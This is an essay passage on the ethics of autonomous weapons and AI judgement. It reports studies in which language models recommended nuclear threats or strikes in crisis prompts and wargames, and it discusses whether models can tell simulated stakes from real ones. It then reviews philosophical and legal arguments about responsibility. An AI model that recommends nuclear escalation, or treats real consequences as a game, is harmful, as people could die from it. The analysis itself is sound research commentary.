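Jensen and colleagues asked a simpler question many more times. Two experts in international relations wrote 151 short scenarios, 76 about whether to escalate a crisis and 25 each about arms control, stopping another country's nuclear programme, and starting one's own. The team turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing which country had to decide and adding a few sentences. Eight models answered every prompt five times, giving 380,560 responses.

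In the escalation scenarios, a model had to recommend one of five options: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. Models recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. They recommended nuclear threats much more often. Together, the two nuclear options ranged from 8% of responses for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models.

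The gap between this result and the nuclear strikes in 95% of Payne's games comes partly from counting whole games rather than single choices. Payne's players together made about 31 choices per game. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, 47% of the games would contain at least one. The rest of the gap probably comes from differences in the models and the set-up. Only GPT-5.2 was in both studies, and Jensen and colleagues asked for a single recommendation, with no score, no rival and no territory to lose.

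Small changes in the question could change the answer:

- *Asking again.* All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24% of them, the same model chose a nuclear option at least once and a non-nuclear one at least once. The researchers shuffled the options each time and used a setting that leaves some randomness in the answers.
- *The country.* Models recommended nuclear options 31% of the time when North Korea had to decide and about 10% of the time when it was the United States, in otherwise identical scenarios.
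- *The wording.* Adding that the country's survival was in danger, and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response, raised the rate by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM. It had no significant effect on the other five. A version that mentioned a tactical strike instead affected only DeepSeek.

Jensen and colleagues also cite research in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they had to reason in Japanese instead of English.

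This inconsistency doesn't look much like a moral principle. A person who thought it wrong to threaten to burn a city would not think so only in Japanese, or only on three tries out of five. It doesn't look like good strategy either, because the best move in a given position doesn't change when somebody asks again. Tetlock's work on redescribing trade-offs shows that human moral judgement is also sensitive to wording, but Jensen and colleagues didn't test people on the same scenarios.

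The models were not consistently hawkish or dovish. Claude was among the least forceful in a crisis, yet it turned down cooperation on arms control more often than five of the other seven models. The multiple-choice format may partly explain this. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of the questions, models picked it in 14 of 24 responses about arms control. All 14 proposed cooperating on certain conditions, which had not been an option.

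The effect of the country suggests another explanation. When China was deciding, a quarter of the responses in that sample mentioned its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. So the models may partly have been predicting what China or North Korea would do, rather than choosing on moral or strategic grounds.

### Moral choice or game move

Payne's models may also have been playing a role. The prompts described one leader as cautious and intellectual and the other as cunning and unpredictable, in countries called State Alpha and State Beta. Payne answers that each model played both leaders and kept its own style in both roles. That rules out the assigned personalities as the source of each model's style, but a model could still have a consistent style of playing games.

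If a model has every reason to think that nobody will die, choosing a nuclear strike isn't murder, and the choice is weak evidence of what the model would do if the missiles were real. People often destroy cities in strategy games, and hardly anyone thinks this shows how they would behave as president.

Researchers can test whether people choose differently when the harm seems real than when it is hypothetical. In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) gave 20 volunteers £20 each and 20 chances to spend up to £1 of it on protecting a stranger from an electric shock. Whatever they kept could multiply to as much as £200. The volunteers met the stranger, felt a mild sample shock themselves, and watched the stranger's hand on video after each choice. The stranger was working with the researchers and the video was a recording, but nearly everyone believed the setup,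 and the researchers left out four people who had serious doubts. Another 26 people only read a description of the experiment and said what they would do.

People who only imagined the shocks said they would keep £1.53 on average. Those who thought the shocks were real kept £12.52, and every one of them kept something. Of 88 other people asked to predict the result, 74% expected people to keep less when the shocks were real.

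The two groups differed in more than whether the shocks were real. The group facing real shocks made 20 choices and watched a video each time, while the other group read a short text and answered a single question. When FeldmanHall and colleagues gave people more detail about the imaginary situation, their answers moved closer to what people had done in the real one, so some of the gap arose because the imaginary version lacked detail.

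AI models don't necessarily err in the same direction as people. People tend to be kinder in imagination than in fact, and those who only imagine the experiment can feel generous without losing any real money. In Payne's games, all a model could lose by showing restraint was the game itself. A model might therefore be more ruthless in a simulation than in a real crisis, or it might behave identically in both.

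The obvious experiment is to give a model the same crisis twice and change only whether it has reason to believe the consequences are real. The benchmark's framing sentences only raise the stakes inside the story, without indicating whether the story is true. The experiment is hard to do well. FeldmanHall's team needed an actor, a shock machine and a set of films to convince their volunteers, and then a questionnaire to check that it had worked. Telling a model "this is real" is much less convincing, and a model that wrote that it believed this might just be going along with the scenario.

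A language model also has fewer ways than a person to check whether its choice has real consequences. The volunteers could have knocked on the stranger's door, but a model that receives only text can't do anything similar, and a military headquarters could send it the same text as a researcher running a simulation. If it answered "Limited Nuclear Use" both times, its reasoning might match word for word, and whether anyone died would depend on what people had connected to its output.

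A drone operator who fires at a lorry in what she believes is a training simulator, when the pictures are actually live, kills the driver without having decided to kill anyone. She may have been careless, and whoever switched the feed without telling her is certainly to blame. A model might be just as unable to tell simulation from reality every time someone used it, so a developer who wanted it to be safe in a real war would have to make it reluctant to launch in simulated ones too. It would then lose many games, as GPT-5.2 did.

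## Who makes the moral decision when a machine does the calculating?

A draughts program, like a language model, could become deadly depending on what people connect it to. If someone wired Samuel's program to a gun so that every capture fired a shot, it could kill people, but it would reason exactly as before. This suggests that choosing a target differs from choosing a move in what is at stake and who must answer for the result, not in the calculation. On this view, neither machine deliberates morally, and people make the moral decision when they choose the goal, set the limits, and decide where and when to switch the machine on.

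For Phalanx, those people include the engineers who decided what the gun treats as an incoming missile and the captain who puts it into automatic mode while airliners are passing overhead. The planners who gave the block of flats a value of 2 made the same kind of decision.

*No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a reply to Sparrow and to Purves and colleagues, argues that they rely on the incoherent idea of a weapon that makes genuine decisions but is not responsible for them. On this view, a weapon that really decides should be held responsible for what it does, and otherwise somebody else has made the decision. But a six-year-old makes genuine decisions and we don't hold her fully responsible for them, so the idea isn't obviously incoherent. Sparrow's argument depends on there being machines that can decide without being responsible, as she can.

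### When nobody can fairly take the blame

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, starts from the robot aircraft that bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. In his version this is no mistake, and the aircraft has a reason for killing them, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much or that it wants revenge for other robots. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow considers who should stand trial instead:

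- *The programmers.* They are to blame if they were careless. But they may have warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, and a machine that learns from experience can make choices they could neither predict nor control. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.
- *The commander.* An officer who orders an artillery barrage answers for the shells that land off target. But she chose what the artillery would aim at, whereas this weapon chooses for itself. The more it does so, the less fair it is to punish her for its choice.
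- *The machine.* Blame makes sense only if punishment does, and punishment has to make the offender suffer. An army could lock the robot up or destroy it, but this would be punishment only if people would feel they had wronged the robot on finding out that it was innocent. As in Madock's argument, a robot that could suffer in that way would be no more expendable than a soldier.

Sparrow thinks a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. Otherwise, he argues, an army treats its enemies like vermin. He also thinks the families of the dead are entitled to know who killed their relatives and why. He concludes that it is wrong to use a weapon if nobody can fairly answer for what it does.

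Sparrow's argument covers fewer weapons than his paper's title suggests. He accepts that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were like artillery, and that the officers who used them were responsible for the results. He worries about machines that act on ends of their own but can't understand what they are doing, and he compares them to child soldiers. Unpredictability alone doesn't put a machine in this group. Samuel's program surprised him, but its goal was still the one he had set. The missile program doesn't surprise anyone who can check its arithmetic. So for weapons that reason like game programs, Sparrow's argument leaves the commander responsible, as someone who locates the moral decision outside the machine would expect.

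### How reliable a weapon has to be

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, deny that even Sparrow's more independent machines would leave a gap in responsibility. (This is the Thomas Simpson who wrote about move 37.) They argue against Sparrow using his own example of child soldiers. Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army, abducted children in Uganda and neighbouring countries and armed them. Simpson and Müller hold him and his adult lieutenants responsible for the children's killings, even though the children could make some decisions for themselves, because people who give weapons to someone not competent to use them are at least negligent. They accept that nobody may be fully responsible when a ten-year-old kills someone and his parents couldn't have foreseen it, but armies, unlike those parents, know what they are sending into battle.

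This works well against commanders who ought to know better, but less well against an officer whose weapon has patrolled for 10,000 hours without attacking anyone it shouldn't. It would be odd to call her negligent for sending it out again. For cases like hers, Simpson and Müller borrow the engineering idea of a *tolerance level*, which is how reliable a system has to be, given what greater reliability would cost, what the system is good for, and who bears the risk if it fails.

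Suppose a bridge built for vehicles of up to 5 tons collapses. If someone drove a 7-ton lorry over it, the driver is to blame. If the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is to blame, and the official who inspected it probably is too. But if the collapse followed the kind of rainfall expected only once in 300 years, there may be nobody to blame, because the money needed to make the bridge that strong could do more good elsewhere.

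Someone can also be responsible without being to blame. Simpson and Müller imagine that regulators accept that one in 1,000 people who take the malaria drug mefloquine will hallucinate. The company that sells it might owe compensation to a patient who hallucinates, but it has done nothing wrong if the drug is worth having overall.

Public authorities would set a weapon's tolerance level, which might allow it to attack one non-combatant for every 100 combatants. Engineers would have to meet that level, and commanders would have to keep to the approved conditions of use. If they all did their jobs, nobody would be to blame for that non-combatant's death. Simpson and Müller therefore close Sparrow's responsibility gap by giving each group a duty, but they accept that some deaths would be nobody's fault.

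They think the crucial question is whether the weapon distributes risk fairly, not whether someone is responsible for every death. An army that sends robots keeps its own soldiers safe, while civilians on the other side, who never agreed to this, face the danger of a malfunction. To work out when that is fair, Simpson and Müller compare policies for a population of 20 million people, each of whom starts with a 1 in 500,000 risk of dying. (The first two policies come from the philosopher James Lenman.)

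| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| No policy | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

Policy F leads to fewer deaths than E, but it makes a million people five times as likely to die for the benefit of everybody else. Policy G is unequal too, but it lowers everyone's risk. An egalitarian would prefer H, but armies don't have that option, because taking soldiers off the battlefield removes their combat risk altogether. Simpson and Müller argue that autonomous weapons can be like G. The risk to civilians from a force that includes these weapons has to be lower than the risk from an all-human army, and as low as technology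 allows. Simpson later proposed the same two conditions for weapons nobody can fully explain.

A lower death toll doesn't guarantee that a weapon is like G. Suppose it kills half as many civilians as human soldiers would but often mistakes irrigation pipes for rocket tubes. Townspeople are much safer than before, but farmers are in more danger, so the weapon is like F. Simpson and Müller say that a risk must be justifiable to each person who faces it, and the farmers could reject this one. A regulator would have to find out which civilians the weapon kills as well as how many.

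The comparison with r<sub>1</sub> also assumes that the war would happen anyway. If governments start more wars because robots have made fighting safer for their own soldiers, the villagers should compare their risk with what it would have been in peacetime. Simpson and Müller, who favor regulating the robots over banning them, call this objection serious and leave it open.

Sparrow could say that none of this deals with respect, which he thinks an army owes to enemy soldiers too. Simpson and Müller reply that what counts as disrespectful depends partly on convention. People now accept artillery, which kills at a distance and in large numbers, and they may get used to robots as they got used to self-checkout tills. They may well do so, but people also got used to public hangings, so getting used to something doesn't show that it is acceptable.

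### A robot that may do what its operator may not

Simpson and Müller judge a weapon by the risks people face before anyone knows whom it will kill. Francis and Karhu (2023), in *Getting machines to do your dirty work*, use a similar idea to argue that people may sometimes program a machine to do something that would be wrong for a human to do. They therefore reject the natural assumption that people should program a machine to do whatever an impartial human ought to do in its place.

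Their main case is a medical robot looking after three unconscious patients. Ali has blood type A, Bianca has type B and Annabelle has type AB. All three have a disease that will soon develop into an A stage, a B stage or an AB stage. Each stage is equally likely, and all the patients will have the same one. A stage is harmless to the patient whose blood type matches it and kills the other two. The robot can then give a drug to all three patients or to none. The drug reverses the effect, killing the patient who would have lived and curing the others:

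| Stage | Who dies without the drug | Who dies with the drug |
|---|---|---|
| A | Bianca and Annabelle | Ali |
| B | Ali and Annabelle | Bianca |
| AB | Ali and Bianca | Annabelle |

Suppose a doctor is operating the robot by hand and sees that the disease has reached the A stage. Ali will be fine if the doctor does nothing. If she gives the drug, she kills him to save the other two, and most people think it would be wrong for her to do that.

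Now suppose the doctor has to program the robot before the disease develops, and nobody can change the program afterwards. Each patient has a two in three chance of dying without the drug and a one in three chance with it. As far as anyone can tell, programming the robot to give the drug is better for Ali, Bianca and Annabelle, so it seems permissible. If the disease then reaches the A stage, the robot will kill Ali, which the doctor could not have done herself at that point.

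One objection is that the doctor already knows she will later think it wrong to give the drug, whichever stage the disease reaches, so it looks irrational to arrange for it now. Francis and Karhu answer by imagining a separate drug for each patient. Ali's drug halves his chance of dying and affects nobody else, so the doctor should clearly give it to him. She should give Bianca and Annabelle theirs for the same reason. But giving all three drugs has the same result as giving the original one.

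The philosopher Johann Frick has proposed a test that would rule the program out. He thinks a procedure is permissible only if every step, including those a machine carries out, can be justified to each person at the time it happens. When the robot gives the drug, nobody could justify that step to Ali. Francis and Karhu reply that calling the robot's action justified or unjustified is a category mistake, because machines are not moral agents. They argue that only the doctor's programming needs a justification, and that she has one.

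If they are right, a machine's output is not a moral choice, and asking whether a good person would have done the same in its position is a poor way to judge it. It would be better to ask what the programmers knew, whom they put at risk, and what they could say to those people. But the example doesn't show that machines could never choose morally. Francis and Karhu assume that today's machines can't, and their example would work equally well if a clockwork timer released the drug.

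The argument also doesn't excuse every machine that harms people. Each patient gains from the program, but the family in the farmhouse gains nothing from a drone that will kill them to protect a town on the other side. The drone's programmers could justify it to the family in this way only if it made them safer than they would otherwise have been, as Simpson and Müller require.

It also matters that nobody can interfere with the robot. If a nurse could unplug it once the stage was known, she would apparently have to do so to save Ali, and programming it would have been pointless. Francis and Karhu suggest that she might instead be permitted to let it run, just as people may stick to the result of a fair lottery. In war this creates an awkward choice, because most proposals for controlling autonomous weapons call for someone to be able to step in.

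### What the victim can complain about

Ali's relatives might accept that the doctor did nothing wrong and still think someone wronged Ali. The philosopher Linda Eggert explains why this is hard to make sense of. A right not to be killed normally goes with other people's duty not to kill, so violating the right means breaching the duty. Machines make choices that kill people, but they have no duties to breach. If the humans involved have done everything they should, it isn't clear who has violated the victim's right.

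One response is to call the death bad luck, like being struck by lightning. Eggert finds this inadequate because people's rights would then not count whenever a machine did the killing. Another response is that a right can be violated without anyone breaching a duty, as the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson held. But that would mean a falling boulder could also violate someone's rights.

Designers could also make a machine behave as though it had duties. Eggert compares such a machine to a person in a closed room who looks up answers to moral problems in a rulebook. The answers may be correct, but she thinks a moral agent also has to recognise what is at stake and want to get it right. This requirement is close to the right-reasons objection. She leaves open which decisions it applies to, though it probably applies to sentencing someone in court and doesn't apply to sorting recycling.

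Eggert thinks the hardest problem is that reducing harm may conflict with making amends for it. Suppose soldiers would kill five civilians by mistake in a battle and autonomous weapons would kill three. Relatives of the five could demand an inquiry and perhaps a trial, while relatives of the three might be told that everybody had followed the rules. Compensation without blame, as in the case of the malaria drug, would give the relatives of the three something. It would also be hard to tell the two people saved by using the weapons that they should have died so that someone could be prosecuted.

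Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology who campaigns against autonomous weapons, argues that people cannot legitimately delegate the authority to kill to an automated process. Moor had said that people can give decision-making power to a computer, much as Americans give it to a president. But Asaro thinks the authority to kill includes an obligation to consider whether this particular killing is justified, and a machine can't take on an obligation. Trying to give it that authority is therefore a category mistake, like appointing a thermostat as a child's guardian when it can keep the child warm but can't take on a guardian's obligations.

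Francis and Karhu could agree that the robot has no authority, but they would say that the doctor exercised hers when she programmed it. So a weapon avoids Asaro's objection if the officer who sends it out has, in effect, already decided to kill whoever it kills. A dispute in the *Harvard National Security Journal* is mainly about whether she can decide that in advance.

### Deciding before the target appears

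In a 2023 article, the international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller argued that an autonomous weapon doesn't decide anything in the human sense, and that the person who programs it is responsible for determining what kinds of people and objects it will attack. He also accused critics of idealising human soldiers, who are biased, frightened and tired. He expects machines to eventually comply with the laws of war better than soldiers do.

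Schwarz and Renic, a political theorist and an ethicist, replied that hardly any critic thinks soldiers are mostly good. They object to a machine taking over a role that people had always understood to require human judgement. They agree with Heller that machines don't decide as people do, but they draw the opposite conclusion, that a machine shouldn't be given that role because it can't understand what it means to kill someone.

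Heller granted that nobody can know in advance every target a weapon will attack. Schwarz and Renic ask whether programming a weapon without that knowledge is the same as deciding to kill someone in the moment. Heller also pointed to "reconnaissance by fire", in which soldiers shoot at places where the enemy may be hiding, without knowing who is there. Schwarz and Renic answer that those soldiers at least know what a human being is and what shooting one means.

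That is true, but the officer who programs a weapon knows it too. She differs from the soldiers mainly in how much of the situation she can foresee. If she sets a weapon to attack submarines in one stretch of sea for the next hour, she has more or less decided to sink any submarine that enters it. If she releases a thousand drones for a month to attack armed men, she has decided almost nothing about a boy with an old rifle who is guarding his goats. So the more tightly people limit a weapon's targets, area and time, the more plausible it is that they make the moral decision in advance.

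Having a person approve each target doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Schwarz and Renic cite reporting that people using the Pentagon's Project Maven software could sign off on as many as 80 targets in an hour, or one every 45 seconds. Someone who presses "accept" that often may decide very little, even though they give every order. Sparrow raised a similar worry in 2007 about fighter pilots whose computers label other aircraft as friend or foe, since a pilot who relies on a false label may not be the right person to blame.

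Schwarz and Renic also question Heller's evidence for his optimism about machine vision. He cited a company's own figure of 94.78% accuracy at recognising objects. His figure of nearly 95% for detecting weapons came from a promotional video for a scanner meant for places such as shopping malls and hotels. Neither figure shows much about accuracy on a battlefield, where people hide, smoke blocks the view and the enemy tries to fool the software.

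In his reply, Heller accepts that companies exaggerate, but says his argument doesn't require machines to be perfect. He argues that an army may use an autonomous weapon only where the army can show that the weapon obeys the laws of war at least as well as soldiers would. He thinks weapons may meet this standard soon in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in close fighting in cities. If they never meet it anywhere, he says he will join the campaign against killer robots. He complains that Schwarz and Renic don't say whether any evidence would change their minds.

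Heller also thinks the laws of war need less judgement than his critics suppose, because they mostly rely on things anyone can see, such as a uniform, a tank or a pair of raised hands. A soldier who privately wants to surrender has not surrendered until he shows it. Heller accepts that some cases need a human, such as two boys playing with toy guns. He points out that approving targets too quickly does harm only when the machine is wrong, and that a person who distrusts the machine when it is right may make things worse.

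These points are strongest for distinction, since proportionality has no visible sign like a white flag. Heller's demand for evidence is fair against only part of what Schwarz and Renic say. They predict that autonomous weapons will make war more brutal, and records of civilian deaths could prove them wrong. But they also hold that a machine should not have the authority to kill, which isn't a prediction. Someone who thinks torture is wrong doesn't have to say what statistics would change her mind, though she does have to admit that people may die because of her principle. Heller is right to press Schwarz and Renic to admit the same.

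### Where official rules put the judgement

The 2023 version of the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Commanders can exercise this judgment when deciding where, when and why to use a weapon, so a person doesn't have to approve every attack. The directive also requires senior officials to review many such weapons before the military develops and fields them. Its wording is closer to Heller's position than to Asaro's. The directive doesn't specify what level of judgment is appropriate, so using a weapon for an hour at sea and using one for a month over villages could both be allowed if sufficiently senior officials considered them acceptable.

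The Red Cross wants a stricter standard, with binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force. Governments considered this in Geneva in November 2026, at a conference of the 128 countries that belong to the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), a coalition of campaigners counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding agreement. But the conference works by consensus, and the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons.

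*'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations, while Jurist attributes the outcome to opposition from both countries. The conference instead told a group of government experts to draw up an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, and put off deciding whether it will be binding. The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a significant step forward, but the Red Cross said it regretted the result.

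The experts will have to settle when a person must exercise judgement. If they require someone to approve each target, countries could not use the Russian V2U as it reportedly works now. If they require only that a commander choose the area and the types of target, both the V2U and a drone that finds the boy with his goats might be allowed.
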